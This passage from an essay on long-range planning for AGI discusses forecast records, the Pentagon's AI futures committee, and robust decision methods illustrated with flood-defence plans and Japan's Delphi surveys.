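Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. Company leaders were also too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that what they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. In 2025, many of them expected AGI in two to five years. If those forecasts slipped by the same proportion, AGI would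 arrive between 2027 and 2040. This is a very crude rule, since the record behind it covers only short forecasts.

However, most forecasters, like Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The record is therefore a good reason to expect capabilities earlier than the median forecast, but not to expect tax revenue or unemployment to change earlier than forecast.

### The Pentagon's AI futures committee

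The United States has written part of the fourth view into law. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), U.S. Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The section is part of the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee. Its other members include the department's chief AI officer, the second-in-command of each armed service and of the National Guard Bureau, and the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance. The secretary can add others.

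Congress gave the committee these main duties:

- Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including AGI.
- Analyse where current models, new kinds of chip and other technologies that could lead to AGI are heading, over several time horizons.
- Assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and develop defences against their use of it.
- Examine how advanced AI would affect military commanders, including people's ability to override it.
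- Estimate the money, staff and infrastructure the department would need, and set measurable goals.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the department has to publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027.

It is not clear whether the committee exists. In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public document as of 30 June 2026 showing whether the department had set up the committee or held a meeting. The law doesn't require the department to announce either. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days. The report, if it appears, may be the first firm evidence of what the committee has done.

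Even a committee that started on time might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget. They worry that its very senior members will delegate the work to people who can write a report but can't settle disagreements between services. They see more promise in the 11 months after the deadline, when the committee could put its findings into practice if Congress keeps asking about them.

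The same department has set a discouraging precedent. Its council for coordinating work on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about a report by congressional auditors. Officials blamed other priorities. Four parts of the department told the auditors they had run into problems in that period that the council could have helped with.

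The department's leaders may also have different goals from Congress. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, contrasts the act's caution with the department's AI strategy, which treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned AI. A committee of those leaders could read its mandate mainly as an instruction to adopt advanced AI faster.

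### Proposals for preparedness

Negele and colleagues want the President of the European Commission to order an AGI Preparedness Report, partly modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness. The report would examine how Europe can benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, prepare its institutions and societies for rapid change, and help keep the world stable. They judge Europe unprepared because it hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, its governments know little about progress at the leading companies, and its AI strategies are not integrated enough to deal with AGI. They ask for a report instead of recommending specific measures, which suggests that even people who take AGI very seriously are unsure what a government should do about it.

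Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Akiko Murakami, head of Japan's AI safety institute, co-chair the World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence*. The council's May 2026 briefing paper, "Timelines and Policy Preparedness", argues that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive has become an excuse for delay, and that policymakers need preparation more than predictions. It recommends scenario planning, evidence-based governance and "no-regrets" actions, which are worth taking whenever AGI comes. This position is softer than making AGI the main case, and it overlaps with the search for robust plans.

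The Millennium Project (2026), a futures research think tank, interviewed 55 AI thinkers on 22 questions. It published the results with approaches to national and global governance and five scenarios for how the governance of AGI could unfold by 2035. The group's chief executive, Jerome Glenn, thinks the initial conditions of AGI matter most because there may be no second chance to correct them. If he is right, governments would have to agree on rules before AGI exists, because a plan that addressed it only afterwards would be nearly useless.

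Washington has also created a body with a much shorter horizon. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that President Trump announced the group in October 2026 after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies. The group soon adopted a charter, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that it has told AI companies to report incidents. A body that works in 120-day periods can respond to events, but others have to do long-term planning, such as for pensions in 2060.

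### A target that nobody has defined

Critics object that planners can't prepare for AGI if nobody agrees on what it is. Congress left the term undefined in the law that created the Pentagon committee. Kraus notes that an earlier draft referred to matching or exceeding human intelligence across "most cognitive tasks", while DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses IBM's definition, which says "any task". A committee could reasonably decide that AGI already exists under the draft's wording and is far off under IBM's. The definition can also change the advice. In war games that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

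AI systems' uneven abilities make the problem worse. A system that outperforms people in 80 per cent of fields may be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields make up the other 20 per cent. Sarma and colleagues respond that planners should track several abilities instead of waiting for one threshold.

A stronger reply is that many planners can plan for the effects of AI without referring to AGI. A pensions official needs to know what happens if wages fall to half their present share of national income, whatever the technology responsible is called. British fiscal forecasters have already calculated the tax loss from such a fall without mentioning AGI. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep "when AGI arrives" out of a law or a budget, but it doesn't justify ignoring an economy in which machines do most of the work.

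### Forecasters with an interest in the answer

Many of the boldest forecasts come from people who sell AI or raise money to build it. Their companies' spending, which RAND puts at more than $300 billion a year, is limited as independent evidence that they believe what they say, because the same executives make both the forecasts and the investments. A company may also invest because it fears that a rival will develop the technology first. Forecasters, researchers and company staff also know one another, so their errors may be correlated. The tests can involve a conflict of interest too. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks on which Todd scored the forecasts, and had access to most of its problems and solutions.

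Supporters can concede most of this and leave out the companies' forecasts, because the 2026 panel's figures still give about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The panel's experts include some industry leaders, but superforecasters, who mostly have less at stake, gave a slightly earlier median. Independent forecasters have also recently underestimated progress by more than company leaders overestimated it. And AI has solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, which leaked answers can't explain.

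### From capability to economic effect

The gradualists' point about slow adoption also applies to AGI, which could exist for a long time before it changes an economy. Sarma and colleagues separate the date when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from the date when people use it widely and the date when it alters society. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

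If AGI arrived in 2035 and took two to four decades to raise productivity, as electricity did in American factories, its main economic effects would come between 2055 and 2075. That is after Indonesia's plan ends but within the period covered by the British fiscal projections. The objection is therefore much stronger against a 20-year economic plan than against a 50-year one.

The argument that AI will spread slowly hardly applies to security. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, even if only a few people can use it. Supporters of planning for transformative AI also doubt that electricity is a good guide to how fast AI will spread, because software spreads through existing networks and a sufficiently capable AI could help firms install it and reorganise around it. This can't be tested with current data, because no system so far has been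 able to do most of a firm's reorganising for it. For now, defence planners have better reason than economic planners to treat AGI as a near-term case.

### The cost of a wrong bet

Planners who prepare for AGI and don't get it will have spent money and attention that other problems needed. Sarma and colleagues list some of the harms of acting too early. Badly designed regulation can protect large companies from new competitors, hold back open-source software and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions it prevents. They also warn that people can use a small chance of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending on precaution.

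For a finance ministry, the most expensive mistake would be to count on the boom. A British government that expected growth from AGI to repair the public finances might delay by ten years the fiscal tightening of 3.8 per cent of GDP that the baseline requires. If the boom never came, debt would be higher by about 38 per cent of GDP, plus a little interest, than if the government had acted on time.

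The usual reply is that preparation is useful even if AGI is late. In an ordinary recession, or with AI no better than today's, it would still help to have officials who can test AI systems, better information about what those systems can do, and a benefits system that can cope with a sudden rise in unemployment. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take a similar approach to defence. They advise the United States to keep its long-term options open and concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, through measures such as making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

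This reply is persuasive about those measures, but it weakens the argument for making AGI the main case. If a measure is worth its cost in every future, a planner can adopt it without deciding that AGI is likely. The fourth view makes a practical difference only for expensive measures that pay off if AI is transformative and waste money if it isn't, such as replacing taxes on wages or halting the expansion of universities. For those, a 30 per cent chance by 2045 may justify drafting the legislation now, but putting it into force is harder to justify. A finance ministry could also make AGI the main case for costs but not for expected revenue, by preparing for the loss of wage tax without assuming that extra growth will make up for it.

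## The fifth view: plans built to hold up across many futures

Some planners look for robust plans, which do acceptably well in many futures, instead of choosing a main case. Most of their methods come from defence and water management, where people have had to make long-lived decisions without knowing what they would face. The methods are most useful for the expensive measures that the fourth group struggles with, because a government can often do the cheap part of such a measure now and leave the rest until it knows more.

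### Choosing a plan by its regret

Robust planners usually compare plans by their regret, which they calculate separately for each future:

regret of a plan in a future = best score any plan achieves in that future − this plan's score

In this invented example, a country must choose between three plans for 2045, each scored out of 100. The ordinary plan keeps taxes on wages and expands the universities. Full reorganisation immediately replaces the wage taxes and halts the university expansion. Under the hedge, the government keeps most of the ordinary plan but drafts new tax and benefit laws now and brings them into force if AI passes a trigger. The table shows each plan's score, with its regret in brackets.

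| Plan | AI reaches a plateau | Steady progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan | 90 (0) | 80 (0) | 10 (60) | 60 |
| Full reorganisation now | 40 (50) | 60 (20) | 70 (0) | 50 |
| Hedge with triggers | 80 (10) | 75 (5) | 50 (20) | 20 |

The hedge isn't the best plan in any of the three futures, but its largest regret is much smaller than any other plan's. The statistician L. J. Savage described a rule called minimax regret, which selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A planner who follows this rule picks the hedge, and doesn't need to assign probabilities to the futures.

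A planner who is willing to use probabilities can check how much they matter. If p is the chance of a take-off and the other two futures are equally likely, the average scores are:

- Ordinary plan: 85 × (1 − p) + 10 × p
- Full reorganisation: 50 × (1 − p) + 70 × p
- Hedge: 77.5 × (1 − p) + 50 × p

The hedge is better than the ordinary plan once the chance of a take-off exceeds about 16 per cent, and full reorganisation becomes better than the hedge at about 58 per cent. Officials who put the chance at 20 per cent and 50 per cent can therefore agree on the hedge without settling their disagreement about the odds. An official who puts it at 2 per cent should still prefer the ordinary plan, and would have to settle the odds with the other two before all three could agree.

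The example also shows why "no-regrets" is a slightly misleading name for measures like these. If AI reaches a plateau, drafting laws that nobody uses leaves the country 10 points worse off. That regret is low and probably worth accepting, but a finance ministry would be right to ask who pays for the drafting.

### Robust decision making

Real planners face far more than three futures and rarely know at the start which ones matter. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), showed how to search for the important ones with a computer, an approach they called robust decision making. It addresses deep uncertainty, which they define to include disagreement about which outcomes are good as well as about what will happen.

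Analysts begin by listing the actions a government could take, the uncertainties it can't control, the measures people would use to judge the results, and the relationships that connect them. For a pensions ministry, the actions might be changes to the retirement age and tax rates. One uncertainty would be AI's effect on productivity, and the measures might be public debt and poverty among pensioners. A fiscal model would supply the relationships. A computer then runs each plan through hundreds or even millions of combinations of assumptions and records the plan's regret in each.

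Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment up to 2100, using a simple model that divides the world into a rich North and a poor South. One plan, called No Increase, set a near-term limit on emissions per unit of GDP in both regions. At first it looked robust because it did well across a wide range of assumptions about how fast the economy grows and how fast it becomes cleaner without help from policy.

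The team then used a computer to search, from 500 random starting points, for the combinations of assumptions that made the plan's regret as large as possible. In the worst combination, the South was growing at 7.5 per cent a year and the environment could absorb far more pollution than today, but speeding up the South's move to cleaner growth cost about ten times as much as in the past. Governments that held to the limit would have wrecked the southern economy. On a measure of human development that also includes the environment, No Increase scored −7 and the best alternative scored 6, a regret of 13.

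Knowing how the plan failed, the team repaired it by keeping the limit but allowing governments to relax it whenever meeting it would cost a region more than 1 per cent of its GDP. In the same test, the new plan, called Safety Valve, had high regret in 51 of 2,278 sampled futures, or about 2 per cent. In the worst of these, pollution grew unchecked and caused waves of epidemics. Safety Valve scored −10 there, but even the best plan on the list scored only −2, so the world would have needed a policy that was not on the list, such as better public health.

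Only at this point did the analysts bring in probabilities. The 2 per cent is a share of the futures they sampled and doesn't measure how likely failure is. So they worked out how likely the failures would have to be before governments should choose a different plan. Each of the 51 bad futures would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which gives the bad futures a combined chance of a little under 19 per cent:

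(51 × 10) ÷ (2,227 + 51 × 10) ≈ 0.19

In traditional decision analysis, experts first estimate the probability of every uncertain factor, and the analyst then calculates the best plan for those estimates. Lempert and colleagues reverse this order, leaving one question about probability to the end, when officials can see what depends on the answer. Defenders of scenarios argue that officials need only judge whether a probability is above some threshold, and the method used by Lempert and colleagues calculates that threshold.

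The team also asked colleagues to suggest surprises that might make Safety Valve fail. One was a technological breakthrough that, from 2030, would double the rate at which the economy becomes cleaner on its own. With this surprise included, each bad future had to be only about five times as likely as the others to justify a change of plan, which gave the bad futures a combined chance of roughly 12 per cent. The plan survived, but the test was easy because the breakthrough made the original problem easier. Lempert and colleagues admit that with more time their experts would probably have found a surprise that cast doubt on the plan. They were demonstrating a method on a very simple model and didn't intend anyone to adopt the policy.

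### Adaptive pathways

Safety Valve changes course once, when costs pass a limit. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, explain how to plan a longer sequence of changes. They start from the idea that every policy eventually stops working. A sea wall works until the sea rises too far, and a tax on wages works until it no longer raises the revenue the government needs. A policy's tipping point is the set of conditions under which it no longer meets its objectives, and its "sell-by date" is the year in which those conditions occur.

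The tipping point can be the same in every scenario while the sell-by date varies widely. A wall that protects a town against half a metre of sea level rise has one tipping point, but the sea might reach that level in 2070 or in 2120. Planners don't need to know the exact year. Haasnoot and colleagues consider it enough to know, for example, that a policy will last about 50 years, with a minimum of 40 and a maximum of 60.

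In outline, the method has five stages:

1. Define success in terms that somebody can measure, such as a maximum frequency of floods.
2. Run present policy through many scenarios to see when it starts to miss the targets.
3. List the actions that could close the gap, and estimate a sell-by date for each.
4. Join the actions into pathways, so that a new one begins before the old one fails, and remove the sequences that make no sense.
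5. Choose a few preferred pathways, and decide what to do now, what to monitor and what result should trigger the next change.

The diagram of pathways looks like a metro map. Each line is a policy, a terminus marks its tipping point, and interchange stations show where a government can switch to another policy. In one hypothetical map, present policy starts missing its targets after four years, and there are four possible replacements. A and D last the whole century in every scenario. B fails after about five more years, while C lasts the century in all scenarios but one. A scorecard beside the map compares the cost and side effects of each route, so a government might still choose C if A and D are expensive and it could switch to another policy if C failed.

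The map makes it easier to spot decisions that would close off later options, an effect planners call lock-in. It also shows that a trigger has to come before the tipping point. If a policy will fail in 2050 and its replacement takes 15 years to build, the government has to act on something it can observe by 2035.

Plans that involve no engineering can also have pathways. The British fiscal watchdog has a scenario in which wages fall from 40 to 20 per cent of GDP. The Treasury might treat that as a tipping point for the present tax system, or decide that the system would fail well before then. Either way, it would have to define failure, which a projection on unchanged policy doesn't require.

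### Assumption-based planning

Both of these methods work best with a computer model, and many planning bodies don't have one. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* describes a simpler method that people can apply to an existing plan. Military planners used it first, and companies, universities and a large water district have used it since.

The planners list every assumption in the plan, including those nobody wrote down. They then look for assumptions that are "load-bearing", meaning the plan fails without them, and vulnerable, meaning events could plausibly overturn them. For each of these, they prepare signposts, which are warning signs that the assumption is failing; shaping actions, which make it more likely to hold; and hedging actions, which prepare for the possibility that it won't. Dewar illustrates the two kinds of action with a drive to a restaurant in an unreliable car. Having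 the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

Indonesia's plan for 2045 would be a good candidate. Its income target presumably depends on factories and service companies continuing to hire its young people. That assumption is load-bearing, and cheap automation in richer countries makes it vulnerable. A signpost might be a sustained fall in foreign orders in the industries easiest to automate. Training workers to run automated factories would be a shaping action, and designing support for people who can't find work would be a hedge.

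Dewar finds that a typical exercise reveals at least one or two important assumptions that the planners had not noticed. In late 2000, for example, his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to rely on the long economic boom continuing. The planner was taken aback, then agreed to think about a downturn, but the company was only partly prepared when markets fell. This is modest evidence, and it comes from the method's own inventor, but long-term planners could easily make the same kind of mistake about AI.

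Dewar's method also addresses a weakness of general-purpose scenarios. Outside experts often write scenarios that are vivid and well researched but hard to connect to a particular ministry's decisions. If planners build a scenario by imagining that one of their own load-bearing assumptions has failed, it is bound to be relevant to them. The method is less useful for choosing between plans, because it provides no way to compare the cost of a hedge with the harm it prevents.

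### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier in London is a row of steel gates that can close off the river against high tides and storm surges. Its designers expected it to last until 2030. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, now has a plan of this kind for the estuary that runs to the end of the century. The government approved the first version in 2012, and the agency has already had to revise it.

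For that version, planners assumed the sea would rise 90 centimetres by 2100 but designed the plan to cope with up to 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). They could do this because they didn't commit to one set of works. The agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), describes the plan as a series of possible pathways with a framework for switching between them as climate projections change. Staff check indicators every five years and update the plan every ten, as the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains. The indicators include sea level, the condition of the flood defences and the number of people living behind them.

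The more often the barrier closes, the less time engineers have to maintain it, and the Environment Agency warns that this could make it less reliable. The agency's guidance sets a limit of 50 closures a year. According to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, the builders expected two or three closures a year, but the average since the mid-2000s has been six or seven. Raising the river walls upstream would let the barrier stay open during smaller surges.

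The barrier reached the limit in the very wet winter of 2013-14. London's mayor, Boris Johnson, called for a review of the city's flood plans, according to Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier’s extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014). But the agency didn't rush to build a new barrier, and one exceptional winter was poor evidence that it needed to. This makes triggers hard to design, because one that a single bad year can set off will produce false alarms, while officials who wait for a long-run average to move lose years of warning.

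The first full update came in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists these changes:

| Decision or work | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Deadline for choosing what replaces the present barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Favoured options for the replacement | Two | All options stay open |
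| Planning time for raising defences downstream | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

The replacement has to be working by 2070. In 2012 the agency preferred either to upgrade the barrier where it stands or to build another further downstream, but a new economic review found that the options were now much closer in cost and benefit. The agency therefore kept them all and will reassess them by 2030. This is how an adaptive plan should work. The agency moved deadlines by 10 and 15 years without abandoning the plan, and it didn't commit to its earlier preference.

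In August 2026, however, the Financial Times reported that the barrier might need replacing up to two decades early, at a cost of at least £20 billion, according to the engineering institution IET. Greenwich Wire (2026), drawing on the same report, gives the new dates as 2050 to 2060 and says that officials had not expected to use the gates so often. The cost would exceed the £16.2 billion that the Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates for the entire plan from 2023 to 2100, including a new barrier. That estimate is already about 50 per cent higher than in 2012.

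The current timetable allows 30 years between choosing a replacement and having it in operation. If a new barrier took that long, one needed between 2050 and 2060 would require a decision between 2020 and 2030, and 2020 has already passed. Even if the process took only 20 years, the decision would be due between 2030 and 2040, and the present deadline is 2040, the end of that range. So a plan with regular reviews and good measurements may still have less time than expected, even when the threat moves fairly slowly.

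Nobody can say how much better off London is than it would have been with a conventional plan, because it has only one estuary and can't try two plans there at once. Haasnoot and colleagues quote Dewar and others, who argued in an earlier paper that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that even watching one plan for decades proves little without a rival plan to compare it with.

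### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands, where two-thirds of the country is vulnerable to flooding, has made adaptive planning part of national policy. In 2007 the government set up a commission on how to prevent disasters. Its advice led to a Delta Act and a Delta Programme, which must protect the country from floods and secure its fresh water for generations. In 2010 the programme's head, Wim Kuijken, described the aim as keeping options open and avoiding lock-in while the climate, population and economy remain uncertain.

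Haasnoot and colleagues tested their method on part of this problem, the IJsselmeer, a large lake behind a dam that stores much of the country's fresh water. Their plan is a simplified illustration, not the government's own. They defined success as 100 years with no floods, no harm to nature and a water shortage no more than about once in ten years. In their scenarios, the sea rose 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the population, then about 16 million, fell to 12 million or grew to 24 million.

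Present policy would remain adequate for about 30 years. Small improvements, such as letting the lake's level vary more, would add around ten years. After that, decisions about floods and drought affect each other. As the sea rises, the Dutch could let the lake rise with it, so that excess water still drains out by gravity, or they could keep the lake at its present level and install very large pumps. A higher lake stores more water for droughts, so choosing the pumps would mean giving up that extra storage. The decision about floods would then settle much of the policy on drought.

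An AI plan could contain the same kind of hidden link. For instance, a government's decision to replace income tax with a tax on computing power might also determine where data centres are built, because companies would put them in other countries.

### Robust planning for AI

Full applications of these methods to AI policy appear to be rare. Parts of them are spreading under other names, including the World Economic Forum council's "no-regrets" actions, Frelinger and Mueller's defence strategy and the Government Office for Science's advice to test policies against its scenarios. These are useful steps, but a department that tests one policy in five futures may learn only that it fails in some of them. In a robust decision analysis, the department would compare several policies across many futures, find the conditions under which each one fails and then revise the policies.

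Fiscal watchdogs could do this fairly easily, since they already have the models. They could combine five rates of productivity growth, five wage shares, three interest rates and four dates at which AI's effects begin, which would give 300 futures. Testing ten tax and spending plans, which the Treasury would have to supply, against every future would take 3,000 runs. These runs would include combinations that the British office's separate scenarios miss, such as a boom in which wages collapse and interest rates rise.

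The office would also have to use its model differently. Lempert and colleagues distinguish a model built to predict from one built to generate scenarios. A forecaster removes futures that seem unlikely, because they make the forecast worse. Someone testing a plan should keep them at first, because leaving out a future that matters does more harm than including one that proves impossible. The office would have to vary the relationships in the model, such as the link between age and tax, as well as the numbers.

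The case for the basic idea is strong even without a large analysis. Forecasters with good records disagree about AI, and governments can't wait for them to agree. A robust plan lets officials act on what they do agree about, which may be only that a take-off is possible and that drafting a law is much cheaper than enacting it. It also narrows their remaining disagreement to a more specific question, which in the invented example is whether the chance of a take-off is above or below 16 per cent.

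### Who decides which futures count?

If the invented example leaves out the take-off, minimax regret favors the ordinary plan. That plan is the best in both remaining futures, so its largest regret is zero, while the hedge scores 5 or 10 points lower. A gradualist who thinks a take-off is impossible would leave it out, and a planner who expects one would insist on including it. Minimax regret therefore turns the argument about how likely transformative AI is into an argument about whether it belongs on the list of futures.

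Including every extreme future creates the opposite problem. Suppose somebody adds a fourth future, a runaway boom in which the ordinary plan scores 0, full reorganisation 90 and the hedge 20. The hedge's largest regret rises to 70 while full reorganisation's stays at 50, so full reorganisation now wins, even if everybody agrees that the chance of a runaway boom is one in a thousand. Lempert and colleagues recognise this and other flaws in Savage's rule. For example, it ignores how many people hold a view, and participants can manipulate the result by misrepresenting their expectations.

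Rather than apply the rule mechanically, Lempert and colleagues look for plans with a small regret across most futures, describe the exceptions, and leave officials to decide which of them to bet against. This is sensible, but it brings back judgements of probability. It also works only if someone has imagined the important failures and the model can represent them. Their model did not include schools, so it could not have shown whether education was the best hedge.

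The scores are also open to dispute. A plan that does well on public debt may do badly for people who lose their jobs, and a single score out of 100 doesn't show this. Lempert and colleagues scored each plan on four measures. Some covered only the North and others the whole world, and some left out the environment. A plan that does well on all four is more plausibly robust than one that does best on an average that nobody chose. With AI, the most difficult measure may be human control over important decisions, which people value very differently and can't easily express in money.

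### When the warning comes too late

The hedge works only if the trigger gives the government enough time. If it fires too late and the new laws come into force after most of the damage, the hedge might score 15 in a take-off instead of 50. Its largest regret would then rise from 20 to 55, and full reorganisation would be the better choice, with a largest regret of 50. When the plans are compared by average score, a hedge that always acts too late is never the best choice, because the ordinary plan beats it when a take-off is unlikely and full reorganisation beats it when one is likely. If the trigger has an even chance of firing in time, the hedge can still be the best choice, but the chance of a take-off has to exceed 25 per cent, instead of 16, before it beats the ordinary plan.

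Flood planners have the advantage that sea level changes slowly. Research led by Britain's Met Office and the University of Bristol projects that the sea around Britain will rise by 0.4 to 0.6 metres by 2100, according to Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026). The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) notes that the rise in the estuary has accelerated, but tide gauges can detect this decades before the water comes over the walls, so a check every five years is frequent enough. In the British government's Take-Off scenario, less than five years pass between the first AI systems that outperform experts in almost every field and mass unemployment.

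The warning might be hard to recognise as well as short. Sea level directly affects whether London floods, but AI has no equivalent single measure. A system could pass many tests without changing the economy, or change it through an ability that nobody was testing. The trigger would have to use a measure that changes early and that officials trust, and it is far from obvious what that would be.

Defenders of robust planning can respond by proposing more preparation. A government could pass the new tax and benefit laws now, with rates set at zero until the trigger, and build and test the payment system. This would cost more if AI progress slowed. Suppose this more expensive hedge scores 70 in both the plateau and steady progress but reliably scores 50 in a take-off. Its largest regret is still 20, the same as the original hedge's when the trigger fires in time. But its average score beats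 the ordinary plan's only if the chance of a take-off exceeds about 27 per cent. The less warning a government expects, the more it has to spend before it knows whether the money was needed, and the closer its hedge comes to full reorganisation.

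## Did long-range planners see past disruptions coming?

A hedge depends on early warning, so it matters how well planners have seen past disruptions coming. Planners name a disruption if they describe it recognisably before it happens, date it if they say roughly how soon it will come, and prepare for it if they do something in advance that turns out to help. They can do one of these without another. For example, a town can run a good fire brigade without knowing when the next fire will start, and a government can publish an accurate warning and then ignore it.

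### Japan's Delphi surveys

Roughly every five years since 1971, Japan's government has surveyed experts about the next 30 years of science and technology. According to *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011), no other country has an unbroken series of this kind. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute, now runs the surveys, which are meant to inform national science plans.

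The method is a Delphi survey, a repeated expert questionnaire. Panels of specialists first write a list of "topics", short statements of things that science or technology might achieve, such as an HIV vaccine. Other experts rate how important each topic is and estimate when it will be achieved. In the second round, they see a summary of everyone's answers and can revise their own. The median estimate becomes the predicted year. The latest survey looked ahead to 2055 and had about 836 topics (NISTEP, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い*, 2024). More than 4,700 experts took part (Koiwai, *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測*, 2026).

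The second round of each survey tends to bring experts' opinions together. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *第10回科学技術予測調査 分野別科学技術予測の詳細分析*, found that in the tenth survey it narrowed the range of expected dates for about half the topics and moved the predicted year two or three years later for about a fifth. Agreement makes the results easier to use, but it can hide the views of the few experts who are right.

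Expert panels later judged that about 70 per cent of the topics in the first five surveys had come true. That figure includes topics that had come only partly true, and these make up most of it. The Institute for Future Engineering's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* gives the results about 20 years after each survey:

| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
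| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fall from 28 to 10 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that the experts got worse. In the first survey, they expected about a quarter of the topics to happen fairly soon, compared with less than 2 per cent in the fifth. Later surveys also had more topics about a technology coming into widespread use. The Institute for Future Engineering notes that assessors find these hard to judge and often mark them as partly realised.

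The panels sometimes gave that mark generously. By the end of 2009 they had given it to a 1992 topic about AI that mimics the brain's thought processes, and to one about humanity helping to bring the earth's heat budget into balance. A later assessment, the Institute for Future Engineering's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2022), covered 1,596 topics from the surveys of 1992 to 2001. Its assessors looked for evidence such as press releases and consulted experts about the doubtful cases. They again judged that about 70 per cent of the topics had come true, including those that had only partly done so.

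### Good names, uneven dates

The 70 per cent figure measures how many of the predicted topics came true, regardless of when. The panels found it hard to say exactly when many topics had come true, so they did not compare predicted years with actual ones. Yokoo's account of individual topics gives some idea of how accurate the predicted years were.

Experts described many online services decades before the public could use them. In 1971 they expected a worldwide network for booking travel and hotels by 1980. Experts surveyed in 1992 expected people to be searching electronic libraries of films and television by 2005, the year YouTube opened. But experts were worse at predicting the technology that would provide these services. Those surveyed in 1992 also expected a version of the digital telephone network ISDN to cover almost every country by 2004, but the internet overtook it.

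Experts predicted cloning more accurately in the 1971 survey than in the 1997 one. Experts in the 1971 survey expected scientists to be able to clone laboratory animals from ordinary body cells by 2000, which was about right. Those in the 1997 survey predicted that livestock would be cloned from such cells in 2015. They had answered just before February 1997, when researchers announced that they had already done it with Dolly the sheep, so the predicted date was 18 years too late when the survey was published.

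Experts made the opposite error about a treatment to prevent cancer from spreading, which they expected to be roughly 15 years away for more than three decades. In 1977 they expected it by 1993. In 1992 they expected it by 2007 or 2011, depending on the experts' field, and in the ninth survey, in 2009, they expected it by 2023.

Experts were too optimistic about some topics and too pessimistic about others. In the life sciences, experts in the 1992 survey expected 46 topics to come true after 2010, but assessors found that 29 had at least partly done so by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came true early. Yokoo warns against assuming that a difficult goal must take a long time, and considers Delphi surveys generally unsuited to predicting discontinuous advances. A median leaves out the minority who expect a breakthrough soon. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024)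 acknowledges the same weakness.

The institute has tried to correct for this by also collecting individual experts' suggestions without averaging them. It asks separately for technologies that may not prove feasible but would greatly change society if they did. Kurogi (2025), in *第12回科学技術予測調査*, describes a map of more than 2,300 answers from three such surveys, in which AI attracted a lot of attention from specialists in other fields.

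### How the Japanese surveys treated AI

Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched the surveys for topics that mention AI:

| Survey | Topics mentioning AI |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 13 |
| 1992 | 14 |
| 1997 | 10 |
| 2001 | 5 |
| 2005 | 1 |
| 2010 | 0 |
| 2015 | 6 |
| 2019 | 29 |
| 2025 | 44 |

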